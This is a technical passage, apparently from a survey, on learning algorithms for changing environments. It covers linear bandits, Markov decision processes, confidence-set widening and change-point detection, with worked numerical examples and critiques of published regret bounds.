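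The claim is true for a single parameter, where $\bar\theta_t is an ordinary average$. With two parameters it can fail badly. Suppose an agent plays the action $(1,0)$ while the parameter vector is $(0,0)$, then plays $(1,0.1)$ after the vector has moved to $(0.5,0)$. The rewards are 0 and 0.5. Ignoring noise and regularisation, the only fixed vector that fits both rewards is $(0,5)$. The true vector has moved by 0.5, but the estimate is wrong by about 5, because the agent attributes the change in reward to the small difference between the two actions.

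The faulty proof treats a non-symmetric matrix as symmetric. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample to this step. It also constructs actions for which the claimed limit fails by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The factor is about 5.9 for 3,000 rounds and 18.5 for 30,000.

Touati and Vincent prove a weaker limit, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{dW/\lambda}$. For a variation budget $B$ and ignoring logarithms, the regret is then of order

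$$\sqrt d\,B\,W^{3/2}+\frac{dT}{\sqrt W}.$$

The first term comes from outdated data and the second from noise. The best window is $W=d^{1/4}\sqrt{T/B}$, which gives regret of order $d^{7/8}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The original claim was regret of order $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which would have matched the lower bound that Cheung and colleagues proved for all algorithms.

For 10 features, a million rounds and a budget of 3, the recommended window is about 1,000 rounds under the corrected analysis and about 22,000 under the original. Leaving out constants, the corrected upper bound on regret is about 310,000 and the lower bound is about 67,000. Cheung and colleagues later revised their paper to assume that the available actions are at right angles to each other. Under that assumption, each action provides information about only one component of the parameter, so the error in the example can't occur.

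### Periodic restarts

Zhao and colleagues show that a much simpler method has the same guarantee. The agent runs ordinary LinUCB for $H$ rounds, discards everything and starts again. The best $H$ is again $d^{1/4}\sqrt{T/B}$, which gives about 970 restarts in the example above. The agent doesn't have to store past rounds or maintain a second matrix.

If the designer doesn't know $B$, a second bandit algorithm can choose the period. In the example, it would divide the run into 100 episodes of 10,000 rounds, try one of 11 periods in each episode, and gradually favour those that yield the most reward. The order of the regret stays the same.

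Zhao and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 20 actions, two features and 50,000 rounds, averaged over 50 runs. In one environment, the parameter jumped between four opposite or perpendicular directions during the first half and then stayed constant. Restarts and the sliding window had similar regret, and both had less than discounting. LinUCB without forgetting did worst. In the other, the parameter moved gradually along half a circle. Discounting did best, but it took nearly twice as much computing time.

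The researchers gave all three forgetting methods the true amount of variation, which a designer would rarely know. They also used windows and periods ten times as long as the formula suggests, about 1,500 rounds instead of 150 in the gradual case. The formula omits constants, so it gives a designer only a starting point.

### Closing the gap to the lower bound

According to Touati and Vincent, in 2021 Wei and Luo became the first to reach the $T^{2/3}$ rate for changing linear bandits. Wei and Luo's method detects changes rather than constantly forgetting old data. It does this by running copies of a standard algorithm for different lengths of time on a random schedule.

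Allowing for model error can also improve the regret rate. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) treats a changing linear bandit as constant within a short block of rounds, but with a misspecified model. If the parameter moves by at most $\varepsilon$ within a block, every expected reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of a fixed linear function. The modified LinUCB rule of Lattimore and colleagues then has regret of order $d\sqrt H+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,H$ in a block of $H$ rounds.

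Adding up all the blocks gives $dT/\sqrt H+\sqrt d\,HB$. With the best $H$, this is of order $d^{5/6}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 98,000 in the example, if the designer knows how much the parameter can move in each block. The best block length is about 10,000 rounds, ten times the period for ordinary restarts, because the wider set tolerates more outdated data.

Other papers refine the forgetting methods themselves. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) simplifies discounting and obtains the same regret bound as the best earlier weighted algorithm. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2024) keeps periodic restarts but accounts for how noisy each reward is.

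Touati and Vincent also apply discounting to linear Markov decision processes. Their regret bound over $K$ episodes is of order $d^{5/4}H^2B^{1/4}K^{3/4}$, where $H$ is now the number of steps per episode. With 10 features, 20 steps and a budget of $B = 3$, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only after about 50 billion episodes. When transition probabilities drift, an agent may also have to widen its uncertainty set deliberately.

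### What constant forgetting costs

An agent that forgets at a constant rate never finishes learning, even if nothing changes. Suppose one of two actions is worse by 0.1, and the agent applies the UCB-1 formula with the earlier constants to the last 1,000 rounds only. It then plays the worse action about 130 times in every 1,000 rounds and loses about 13,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 70 for ordinary UCB-1.

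*Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) reports such a permanent loss for discounting in a simulated environment that never changed. It found the sliding window more reliable. But a fixed-length window has the same underlying problem, because the agent must retry each inferior action at least once per window to keep any data on it.

Controllers have a related problem called estimator windup. Without regularisation, a discounted least-squares estimator updates its data matrix by $V_t=\gamma V_{t-1}+X_tX_t^\top$. If the inputs have no component in some direction for a long time, the entry of $V_t$ for that direction shrinks towards zero. The estimate doesn't change meanwhile, but the next faint signal in that direction can change it drastically.

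For example, let $\gamma=0.99$ and suppose the entry for one parameter has reached 100. If the next input is 0.1, a prediction error of 1 changes the estimate by only 0.001. After 1,000 steps without any input for that parameter, the entry has fallen to 0.004. The same input and prediction error now change the estimate by 7. If the error is only noise, a controller that uses the new estimate may make extreme control changes. This can easily happen in a system that works well, because a controller that holds a room at a constant temperature produces little new information about how the room responds to heating.

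Russac and colleagues add $(1-\gamma)\lambda I$ at every step to keep the matrix from vanishing, because a bandit's actions may not cover all directions. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate in the example would change by only 0.1, which avoids the instability. But the agent would still lose what it had learned, because over the 1,000 steps the estimate would have shrunk to 0.4% of its original value and the ellipsoid would have returned to roughly its initial width in that direction.

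Directional forgetting keeps this knowledge by discounting old data only in the direction that the new input tests. One version is

$$V_t=V_{t-1}-(1-\gamma)\frac{V_{t-1}X_tX_t^\top V_{t-1}}{X_t^\top V_{t-1}X_t}+X_tX_t^\top,$$

with no update when $X_t=0$. If $V_{t-1}$ is diagonal with entries of 100 and the input is $(1,0)$, discounting removes 1 from the first entry and the new reading adds 1 back. The second entry stays at 100 for as long as the inputs contain no information about it.

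This stabilises the estimate but can make the uncertainty set invalid. If the second parameter drifts by 0.001 per step, it may have moved by 1 after 1,000 steps, while its nominal 95% interval still extends only 0.2 to either side. To preserve coverage, the agent has to widen the interval by the largest possible drift since it last tested that parameter, or add small test inputs to keep its information up to date.

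## Widening the set on purpose when transition probabilities drift

In a bandit, a sliding window averages each action's recent rewards. In a Markov decision process, the agent tries different actions in different states at different times, so the window can combine transition probabilities from several periods into a model that was never true. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, show that every model in the agent's uncertainty set can then greatly underestimate how easily the agent can move from one state to another.

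They study an agent that runs for $T$ steps without ever returning to a fixed starting state. There are $S$ states with $A$ actions each on average, and rewards have means between 0 and 1. Separate budgets limit how much the mean rewards $r_t$ and the transition probabilities $p_t$ change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)|\le B_r,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\|p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\le B_p.$$

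The benchmark for dynamic regret at each step is now the best long-run average reward the agent could earn if the process at that step lasted forever.

### How a window produces a false model

The diameter of a Markov decision process is the expected time to get between the two states that are farthest apart, under the best policy for that trip:

$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb E\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

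Cheung and colleagues construct an example with two states. State 1 has actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and state 2 has actions $b_1$ and $b_2$. At any time, one action in each state moves the agent to the other state and the other action leaves it where it is. The diameter is therefore always 1. But the actions swap roles three times during the window, and the agent's policy changes once. For a window of 400 steps, this happens:

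| Steps | Actions that move the agent | Agent's state | Action taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | $a_2$, $b_2$ | 1 | $a_1$ | Stays |
| 101 | $a_1$, $b_1$ | 1 | $a_1$ | Moves to state 2 |
| 102–200 | $a_1$, $b_1$ | 2 | $b_2$ | Stays |
| 201–300 | $a_2$, $b_2$ | 2 | $b_1$ | Stays |
| 301 | $a_1$, $b_1$ | 2 | $b_1$ | Moves to state 1 |
| 302–400 | $a_1$, $b_1$ | 1 | $a_2$ | Stays |

The agent has taken $a_1$ 101 times and moved once, and has taken $a_2$ 99 times without moving. The counts for the actions in state 2 are the same. In the averaged model, the best action for leaving either state succeeds with probability 1/101, so the diameter is 101. For a window of $W$ steps, the diameter is $W/4+1$. The three swaps use 6 units of the budget $B_p$, regardless of $W$.

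The uncertainty set around this average contains all transition distributions within a distance of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent took the action during the window. A longer window makes $N$ larger and the set narrower, so models with a small diameter drop out. The table shows the smallest diameter in the set for a run of a million steps and $\delta=0.05$. The last column adds 0.2 to the radius.

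| Window | True diameter | Diameter of the averaged model | Smallest diameter in the set | Smallest diameter after widening by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 101 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 10,001 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 100,001 | 37 | 7.9 |

Before widening, the set excludes the true process in every row because $a_1$ now moves the agent with certainty. With a window of 400 steps, this hardly matters because the set still contains models that are nearly right. In general, the smallest diameter in the set grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{W/\log W}$.

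The diameter limits how much more valuable one state can be than another. If returning to a good state takes 37 steps, an agent that leaves it by accident can lose 37 steps of reward, so a small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in a policy's value. Cheung and colleagues' regret bound therefore multiplies transition errors by the diameter of a model in the set.

The example shows that this bound can become useless, but it does not prove that the agent's regret is large. Cheung and colleagues chose the sequence of policies to fit the swaps, and an optimistic agent might have behaved differently. The problem also arises only when the process changes frequently or continually. If it changes only a few times, most windows contain no change and their averages are sound.

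### Adding a constant to the radius

Their remedy is to add a constant $\eta$ to the radius for transition probabilities. The algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, modifies a standard optimistic method called UCRL2 and repeats these steps:

1. For each state and action, average the rewards and transitions observed in the last $W$ steps.
2. Build an interval for each mean reward in the usual way. For the transition probabilities, use the radius above plus $\eta$.
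3. Find the combination of rewards and transition probabilities in these sets that allows the highest long-run average reward, and the policy that achieves it.
4. Follow this policy until the step number is a multiple of $W$, or until the agent has taken some action in some state as often as in the window before this policy began. Then return to step 1.

In the two-state example, widening by $\eta$ adds $\eta/2$ to the highest probability of moving. With $\eta=0.2$, the smallest diameter in the set is therefore at most 10, however long the window is.

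The general proof works differently, because $\eta$ may be too small to repair such an extreme case. With high probability, the ordinary set contains the average of the true transition probabilities over the agent's visits. If the current process lies outside the widened set, it differs from that average by more than $\eta$, so the process has changed by more than $\eta$ within the window. The budget allows this in only about $B_p/\eta$ separate windows, in which the agent loses at most about $B_pW/\eta$ reward in total. In all other windows, the widened set contains the current process, whose diameter is at most $D_{\max}$, the largest diameter of any process during the run. There, the agent loses about $D_{\max}\eta$ reward per step because of the widening.

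A larger $\eta$ reduces the first cost and increases the second. The longer version of the paper, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), recommends

$$W=\frac{S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{1/2}}{(B_r+B_p)^{1/2}},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{B_pW}{T}},$$

which gives dynamic regret of order

$$D_{\max}\,S^{2/3}\sqrt{A}\,\left[(B_r+B_p)\,T^3\right]^{1/4},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions, both budgets equal to 3 and a largest diameter of 5, this bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only after about 28 million steps.

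For a run of a million steps, these formulas give a window of about 3,800 steps and a widening of 0.11. If the agent visits all 40 state–action pairs equally often, the ordinary radius is 4.2. Since two distributions can be at most 2 apart, the set excludes nothing, with or without the widening. Even for an action that the agent took at every step of the window, the ordinary radius would be 0.66, six times the widening. A longer run doesn't change this much, because both quantities shrink at about the same rate. At the recommended settings, the widening therefore matters more for the proof than for the agent's behaviour. It would affect behaviour more with tighter confidence sets or longer windows.

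Cheung and colleagues also ran simulations with two states, two actions and 5,000 steps. Their methods collected at least 20% more reward than UCRL2 with or without periodic restarts, except in one setting, where the advantage was 12%. They regard the results as evidence for widening, but they did not test a sliding window without it. At the lower level of variation, the formula above gives a window of only 13 steps. With so short a window, the ordinary sets would not have excluded any transition probabilities, so the gain probably came from forgetting old data.

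### When widening is unnecessary

The simulated environment also meets a condition under which Cheung and colleagues prove that no widening is needed. The condition is that, for every pair of states, the same action always leads from the first to the second with probability at least $\zeta$, even if the exact probability changes. Any average of these probabilities is then also at least $\zeta$, so with high probability the ordinary set contains a model with a diameter of at most $1/\zeta$. In the simulation, one action always switched states with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a limit of 5. The two-state example violates the condition because the action that moves the agent keeps changing.

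Stock control can satisfy the condition. If a shop can hold nine units and fills its shelves every morning, the evening's stock depends only on the day's demand. As long as every demand from zero to nine units always has a probability of at least 0.02, the shop can reach any stock level in at most 50 days on average. Without widening ($\eta=0$) and with a suitable window, regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$, with $1/\zeta$ in place of $D_{\max}$. A designer who knows of such reliable actions should therefore not widen the set.

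### Tuning the widening without a known budget

If the designer doesn't know the budgets, a master bandit algorithm can choose $W$ and $\eta$ from a grid, much as one can choose the restart period in a linear bandit. Cheung and colleagues call this method Bandit-over-Reinforcement Learning (BORL). It divides the run into blocks of about $3S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{1/2}$ steps and restarts SWUCRL2-CW with a newly chosen pair of values at the start of each block. The master has to account for how its earlier choices affect each block's starting state, which isn't necessary in a bandit.

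The regret bound has the same order as with known budgets, but the master needs a long run to learn anything. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, there are 36 blocks and 88 pairs, so the master can't try every pair. In the simulation, BORL had only 11 blocks for 35 pairs, yet it collected more reward than the version given the budgets in three of the four settings. Cheung and colleagues attribute this to the master adapting to an environment milder than the worst case, but 11 blocks are too few to identify the best of 35 pairs.

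Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, adjust the widening directly. Their agent uses all the data since its last restart and needs a limit $\bar D$ on the diameter. Whenever it computes a new policy, it proceeds as follows:

1. Set $\eta=1/T$.
2. Find the most favourable model in the widened set, and calculate how much more valuable its best state is than its worst.
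3. If the difference exceeds $2\bar D$, double $\eta$ and return to step 2. Otherwise, accept the policy.
4. While following the policy, add $\eta$ to a running total at every step. If the total after $t$ steps exceeds $4S\sqrt{At\log(SAT/\delta)}$, stop and signal a restart.

Step 3 also tests whether the set still contains the true process. If the set contained any process with a diameter of at most $\bar D$, along with that process's rewards, the difference in value could not exceed $2\bar D$. So if $\bar D$ is correct, a larger difference proves that the set no longer contains the true process, even if the set is not empty. A smaller difference doesn't prove that the set contains the true process, because a wrong model can also have a small diameter.

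Suppose the agent in the two-state example has 400,000 steps of data, state 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives nothing, and $\bar D=1$. Wei and Luo use a wider ordinary radius than Cheung and colleagues, but the calculated difference in value is still about 12, well above the limit of 2. The agent doubles $\eta$ 20 times, from 0.000001 to about 1.05, before it accepts a policy. If it kept using this much widening, the running total would reach its limit after about 30,000 more steps. In a stable environment, the smallest widening is usually enough, so the agent loses almost nothing by using it.

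Combined with Wei and Luo's tests for when to restart, this reduces the regret to order

$$\min\left\{D_{\max}S\sqrt{ALT},\ \ D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+D_{\max}S\sqrt{AT}\right\},$$

where $L$ is one more than the number of changes and $\Delta$ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities. The agent needs to know $D_{\max}$ but neither $L$ nor $\Delta$. For the earlier example with 10 states and a run of a billion steps, the fixed-widening bound is about 41% of the largest possible reward and the new bound about 7%. If all the change happens in ten jumps, the new bound falls to about 1%. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

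If $\bar D$ is too low, the agent widens its set and restarts even when little has changed. If it is too high, the agent tolerates models in which states seem much harder to reach than they are. A designer who knows $L$ or $\Delta$ can start with $\bar D=1$ and double it whenever the agent restarts more often than $L$ or $\Delta$ would explain. If $D_{\max}$, $L$ and $\Delta$ are all unknown, Wei and Luo use BORL to choose $\bar D$. This adds a term of order $D_{\max}(S^2A)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ to the regret bound, or about 13% of the largest possible reward in the same example.

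### Why widening makes a robust agent more cautious

Widening has the opposite effect on a robust agent. Suppose a robot can jump across a gap, staying where it is if the jump fails, or walk around the gap in two steps. With the ordinary radius of 0.1 for the jump's outcome, the success probability can differ from its estimate by up to 0.05. Widening the radius by 0.2 raises this limit to 0.15.

| Estimated success probability | Widening | Optimistic agent expects | Robust agent expects |
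|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 2.2 steps, walks | 2.9 steps, walks |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 steps, jumps | 4.0 steps, walks |
| 0.6 | None | 1.5 steps, jumps | 1.8 steps, jumps |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 steps, jumps | 2.2 steps, walks |

Widening the set makes the optimistic agent try a jump it would otherwise avoid, which gives it new data, but makes the robust agent give up a jump it would otherwise make. With a sliding window, the robust agent loses its remaining data on the jump after $W$ steps, so its set grows further and it has even less reason to try again.

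The two agents also need different amounts of widening. The proof for the optimistic agent still holds if the set sometimes excludes the current process, as long as this doesn't happen too often. The robust agent's floor may be false whenever the set excludes the current process, so its widening must be at least as large as the total change in the transition probabilities within the window.

For example, suppose an action has two possible outcomes, the agent takes it at every step, and its outcome distribution changes by at most 0.0001 per step. With the ordinary radius from the two-state example, a valid radius is

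$$\frac{17}{\sqrt W}+0.0001\,W.$$

The best window is about 1,900 steps, which gives a radius of 0.58. The agent then knows the success probability only to within 0.29. If the change is 100 times slower, the best window is about 42,000 steps and the agent knows the probability to within 0.06.

Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning instead fixes the size of the set in advance. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) starts from a nominal model, such as a simulator or a manufacturer's specification, and allows the true transition probabilities and rewards to differ from it by stated amounts:

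$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{P : d(P,P^o_{s,a})\le\rho_T\},\qquad \mathcal R_{s,a}=\{\nu : d(\nu,\nu^o_{s,a})\le\rho_R\}.$$

Here $P^o$ and $\nu^o$ are the nominal transition probabilities and reward distributions, $d$ is a chosen distance measure, and $\rho_T$ and $\rho_R$ are the permitted deviations. This set is partly motivated by the possibility that the real system may vary over time. But if the centre stays fixed, the radius must cover all the change since the nominal model was built. With a change of 0.0001 per step, a radius of 0.58 around an initially perfect model is guaranteed to suffice for only about 5,800 steps, whereas the windowed set above can follow the change indefinitely.

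*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) has the agent learn the centre of the set from experience. The agent interacts with one environment and looks for a policy that would do well in the worst environment within a chosen distance of the training environment. More data make the centre more accurate, but they don't justify a smaller distance, because the distance allows for differences between training and later use. The training data may also contain little information about the worst case, which could involve states that the agent rarely visited.

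A robust agent that updates its set while the environment changes therefore needs data from something other than its own cautious policy. In their experiments with changing environments, Suilen and colleagues collected data using an optimistic policy with some random actions. This keeps the set up to date, but the robust policy's lower bound does not apply to the rewards the agent receives while exploring.

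## Detecting a change and restarting the learner

A sliding window or a permanently widened set keeps the agent more uncertain than necessary, even when nothing changes. An agent can instead keep all its data until a statistical test signals a change, then discard them and start again. Unlike periodic restarts, this leaves learning undisturbed while the environment is stable. However, the test needs enough readings from after the change, and until it has them, the agent relies on a set that may exclude the truth.

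### Three detection statistics

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, suits a designer who knows how the readings behave before a change and roughly how they would behave after it. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two densities, the detector starts from $W_0=0$ and updates

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\ W_{t-1}+\log\frac{p_1(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right)$$

after each reading $y_t$. It signals a change when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The logarithm is negative on average before the change, which keeps $W_t$ near zero, and positive on average afterwards. For Gaussian readings with standard deviation 1 whose mean rises from 0 to 0.5, it equals $0.5\,y_t-0.125$. Readings of 0.9, −0.2 and 1.1 then take $W$ to 0.325, 0.1 and 0.525.

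Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, quote two classical results. A threshold of $h=|\log\alpha|$ limits false alarms to an average of at most $\alpha$ per reading, and for small $\alpha$ the worst-case average delay is about

$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, $D=0.5^2/2=0.125$. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 readings gives a threshold of 9.21 and a delay of about 74 readings. This threshold is cautious. A closer approximation puts false alarms about 140,000 readings apart, and a threshold tuned to one per 10,000 would cut the delay to about 50.

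A wrong guess of the shift can make the detector much slower. If the mean rises by only 0.25, the logarithm averages zero, so $W_t$ crosses the threshold only by chance, after about 380 readings. The detector is almost useless if the mean falls, so the designer needs a second one for that case.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test needs neither mean in advance. It splits the $n$ readings so far at every possible point $k$ and compares the averages on either side. For Gaussian readings with standard deviation 1, the statistic is

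$$G_k=\frac{k(n-k)}{2n}\left(\hat\mu_{1:k}-\hat\mu_{k+1:n}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu_{a:b}$ is the average of readings $a$ to $b$. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, signal a change when any $G_k$ reaches $\log(n^{3/2}/\delta_F)$. Here $\delta_F$ is the permitted probability of a false alarm, which they set to $1/\sqrt T$ in practice. They also use a variant, the generalised Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds up $e^{G_k}$ over all splits and compares the sum with $n^{5/2}/\delta_F$.

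The GLR test estimates the old mean from data, so it works poorly soon after a restart. For the same shift of 0.5 in a run of 10,000 readings, the statistic reaches the threshold after about 140 new readings on average when there are 1,000 readings from before the change, and after about 245 when there are 200. With only 100 earlier readings, the average statistic never reaches the threshold, so the agent may miss the change for the rest of the run.

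Bayesian online change-point detection tracks the probability of each possible time for the last change. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use a version for readings with $O$ possible outcomes. If an outcome has occurred $c$ times in $n$ readings, the detector predicts it next with probability $(c+1)/(n+O)$. It then compares two ways of predicting the readings since each possible change time $s$, and restarts if for some $s$

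$$\eta\,P_{\text{fresh}}(x_s,\dots,x_t)>P_{\text{old}}(x_s,\dots,x_t).$$

$P_{\text{fresh}}$ multiplies predictions based only on readings from $s$ onwards, while $P_{\text{old}}$ also uses the earlier ones. The factor $\eta$ is about $1/n$.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the second occurred in 20 of the first 100 trials. If it occurs in 12 of the next 20, those 20 results are 116 times as probable under a fresh start as under a model that keeps the earlier data. The required factor is 120, so the detector does not restart the learner. If the second outcome instead occurs in 15 of the 25 trials after the first 100, the factor is about 340 and the required factor is 125, so the detector restarts the learner.

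### The price of looking at neglected actions

The delay is measured in readings of the quantity that changed. If the agent plays the changed action in 5% of rounds, 74 readings take about 1,470 rounds. If it never plays the action, the detector never signals. The agent therefore needs forced exploration, playing some actions on a schedule regardless of how good they look.

Suppose an action is 0.25 worse than the usual one before a change and 0.25 better after it, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the approximate losses when such a change occurs every 30,000 rounds.

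| Share of forced plays | Delay in rounds | Loss from exploring | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,370 | 75 | 1,840 | 1,920 |
| 5% | 1,470 | 375 | 370 | 740 |
| 20% | 370 | 1,500 | 90 | 1,590 |

When changes come $L$ rounds apart, the best share of exploration is about $\sqrt{74/L}$, which is 5% here. With $N$ changes in $T$ rounds, the total loss is about $0.5\sqrt{74NT}$. A designer who expects changes 100 times less often should explore a tenth as much.

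Monitoring several actions raises the number of false alarms, but correcting for this adds relatively little delay because the threshold grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks. With 100 monitored actions, lowering $\alpha$ by a factor of 100 raises the delay from 74 readings to about 110. Having to play all the monitored actions is a bigger problem. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues reduce this burden in linear bandits by monitoring only as many linearly independent actions as there are features. With 1,000 actions and 10 features, monitoring 10 actions is enough, because any change in the parameter changes the reward of at least one of them. But like RLB's test for linearity, this method can miss a single unmonitored action that departs from the model.

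### Wei and Luo's tests on the agent's own rewards

MASTER, the method that Wei and Luo combine with adaptive widening, looks for changes without a fixed list of actions to monitor. It needs a base algorithm, such as LinUCB, that supplies an optimistic estimate $\tilde g_t$ of the best available reward in each round. It also needs a bound $\rho(t)$ on the base algorithm's average regret after $t$ rounds, typically of order $1/\sqrt t$. MASTER then works in blocks whose length doubles each time:

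1. Divide a block of $2^n$ rounds into intervals of length $2^m$, for every $m$ from 0 to $n$.
2. In each interval, schedule a new run of the base algorithm with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$.
3. In each round, follow the shortest scheduled run that covers the round, and pause the others.
4. Apply two tests, and restart everything if either fails.

With $\rho(t)=1/\sqrt t$, a block of 1,024 rounds contains on average 32 runs that last one round, 8 that last 16 rounds, 2 that last 256 rounds and one that lasts the whole block. A new run has no data, so it tries actions that the older runs have abandoned. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and long runs can reveal smaller ones.

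Let $U_t$ be the lowest optimistic estimate in the block so far. In a stable environment it is, with high probability, an upper limit on the average reward any policy can earn. The first test fails if a run of length $2^m$ ends with an average reward of at least $U_t+9\hat\rho(2^m)$, which suggests that some action has improved. The second fails if the rewards since the start of the block fall short of the optimistic estimates by an average of at least $3\hat\rho$, evaluated at the number of rounds in the block so far. Both use the inflated bound

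$$\hat\rho(t)=6\,(\log_2T+1)\,\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(t).$$

The inflation makes the tests useless in runs of ordinary length. For $T=100{,}000$, $\delta=1/T$ and $\rho(t)=1/\sqrt t$, $\hat\rho$ is still about 7.7 after 100,000 rounds, which puts the thresholds at about 69 and 23. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1 and neither test can trigger.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, conclude that the detector is ineffective for runs of up to at least 1.24 billion steps, or 143 billion for a two-armed bandit with Wei and Luo's choice of $\rho$. The 1.24 billion figure is the shortest run in which both tests could fail. Their inequality for the second test alone gives about 80 million steps in the most favourable case. They calculate that MASTER's regret bound exceeds the largest possible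 loss for runs of up to $4\times10^{14}$ steps.

They then ran MASTER and several GLR-based methods on bandits with five actions and 100,000 rounds, averaging over 4,000 runs. In one environment, a random number of actions changed by 0.1 to 0.4 at each change point. In a harder one, the worst action became the best by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05. The table shows the average number of alarms for evenly spaced changes.

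| Actual changes | MASTER, either environment | GLR with forced exploration, larger changes | GLR without forced exploration, larger changes | GLR with forced exploration, smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 137 | 149 | 84 |
| 101 | 0 | 69 | 83 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

MASTER's regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. The GLR methods had lower regret, although they missed most of the smaller changes. Surprisingly, the GLR methods without forced exploration had the lowest regret. With only five actions, ordinary play may have sampled each one often enough, so this result doesn't show that an agent with hundreds of actions can do without forced exploration.

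Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) later raised a more serious objection in *DARLING*. They report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound that they believe is irreparable. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of the random schedule, but still uses the original probabilities. If they are right, the bound has no valid proof, however long the run. Wei and Luo's version for drifting transition probabilities uses the same kind of schedule, so the error may affect its bounds too. The critics have proposed competing methods, but anyone can check the thresholds by substituting numbers into Wei and Luo's formulas.

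### Dedicated detectors for bandits

*DAL* (2025) introduced the competing method for bandits, Detection Augmented Learning (DAL). It combines any algorithm for stable environments with forced exploration and a change detector, which is either a GLR or Shiryaev–Roberts test. When the detector signals a change, DAL resets the algorithm and clears all the histories.

If changes are large enough and far enough apart, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

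$$(N+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{N+1}\right)+\bar\Delta\sqrt{N_e(N+1)T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of changes, $R(n)$ the base algorithm's regret after $n$ rounds, $N_e$ the number of monitored actions and $\bar\Delta$ the largest difference in reward. The first term is roughly what the base algorithm would lose if someone restarted it at every true change, and the second covers forced exploration.

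The exploration schedule behind this bound suits extremely long runs. After the $(k-1)$th restart, the agent plays all $N_e$ monitored actions once every $N_e/\alpha_k$ rounds, with

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sqrt{kN_e}}{2\sqrt T\,\log^2T}.$$

With 10 monitored actions and 50,000 rounds, the first interval is about 166,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole run. The agent is therefore forced to explore at the start, and normally again only after a restart. In their experiments with finitely many actions, Gerogiannis and colleagues also let the detector use rewards from ordinary play, and these rewards must have supplied most of its evidence.

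Those experiments covered eleven artificial benchmarks with 50,000 rounds each, and DAL outperformed the alternatives, including MASTER and methods that received the true amount of change. The changes were often easy to detect. In the linear bandit, each change replaced the whole parameter and typically moved an action's reward by several standard deviations of the noise, which was 0.1, so a couple of readings can reveal it. Shifts of half a standard deviation would take much longer to detect.

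DAL also did well under gradual change, although its guarantee doesn't cover it. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it on bandits whose parameter took a random step every round, against a discounting method that was given the true variation. In the linear bandit, discounting did better once the steps could be longer than about 0.1, a tenth of the longest permitted parameter. With smaller steps, DAL's occasional restarts worked better than constant forgetting.

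### Markov decision processes and continuous control

For Markov decision processes, Alami and colleagues combine UCRL2 with a Bayesian detector for each state–action pair. When any detector detects a change, the agent resets the counts for all pairs.

Their regret bound consists of the total detection delay and a learning term,

$$34\,D\,O\sqrt{A\,T\,K\log(T/\delta)},$$

where $D$ is the largest diameter, $O$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $K$ the number of changes. With a diameter of 5, 10 states, 4 actions, 10 changes and $\delta=0.05$, this term is below the largest possible loss only after about 2.9 billion steps. Alami and colleagues describe their bound as the first of order $\sqrt T$, but Wei and Luo had already claimed that rate in 2021 for agents that know the largest diameter.

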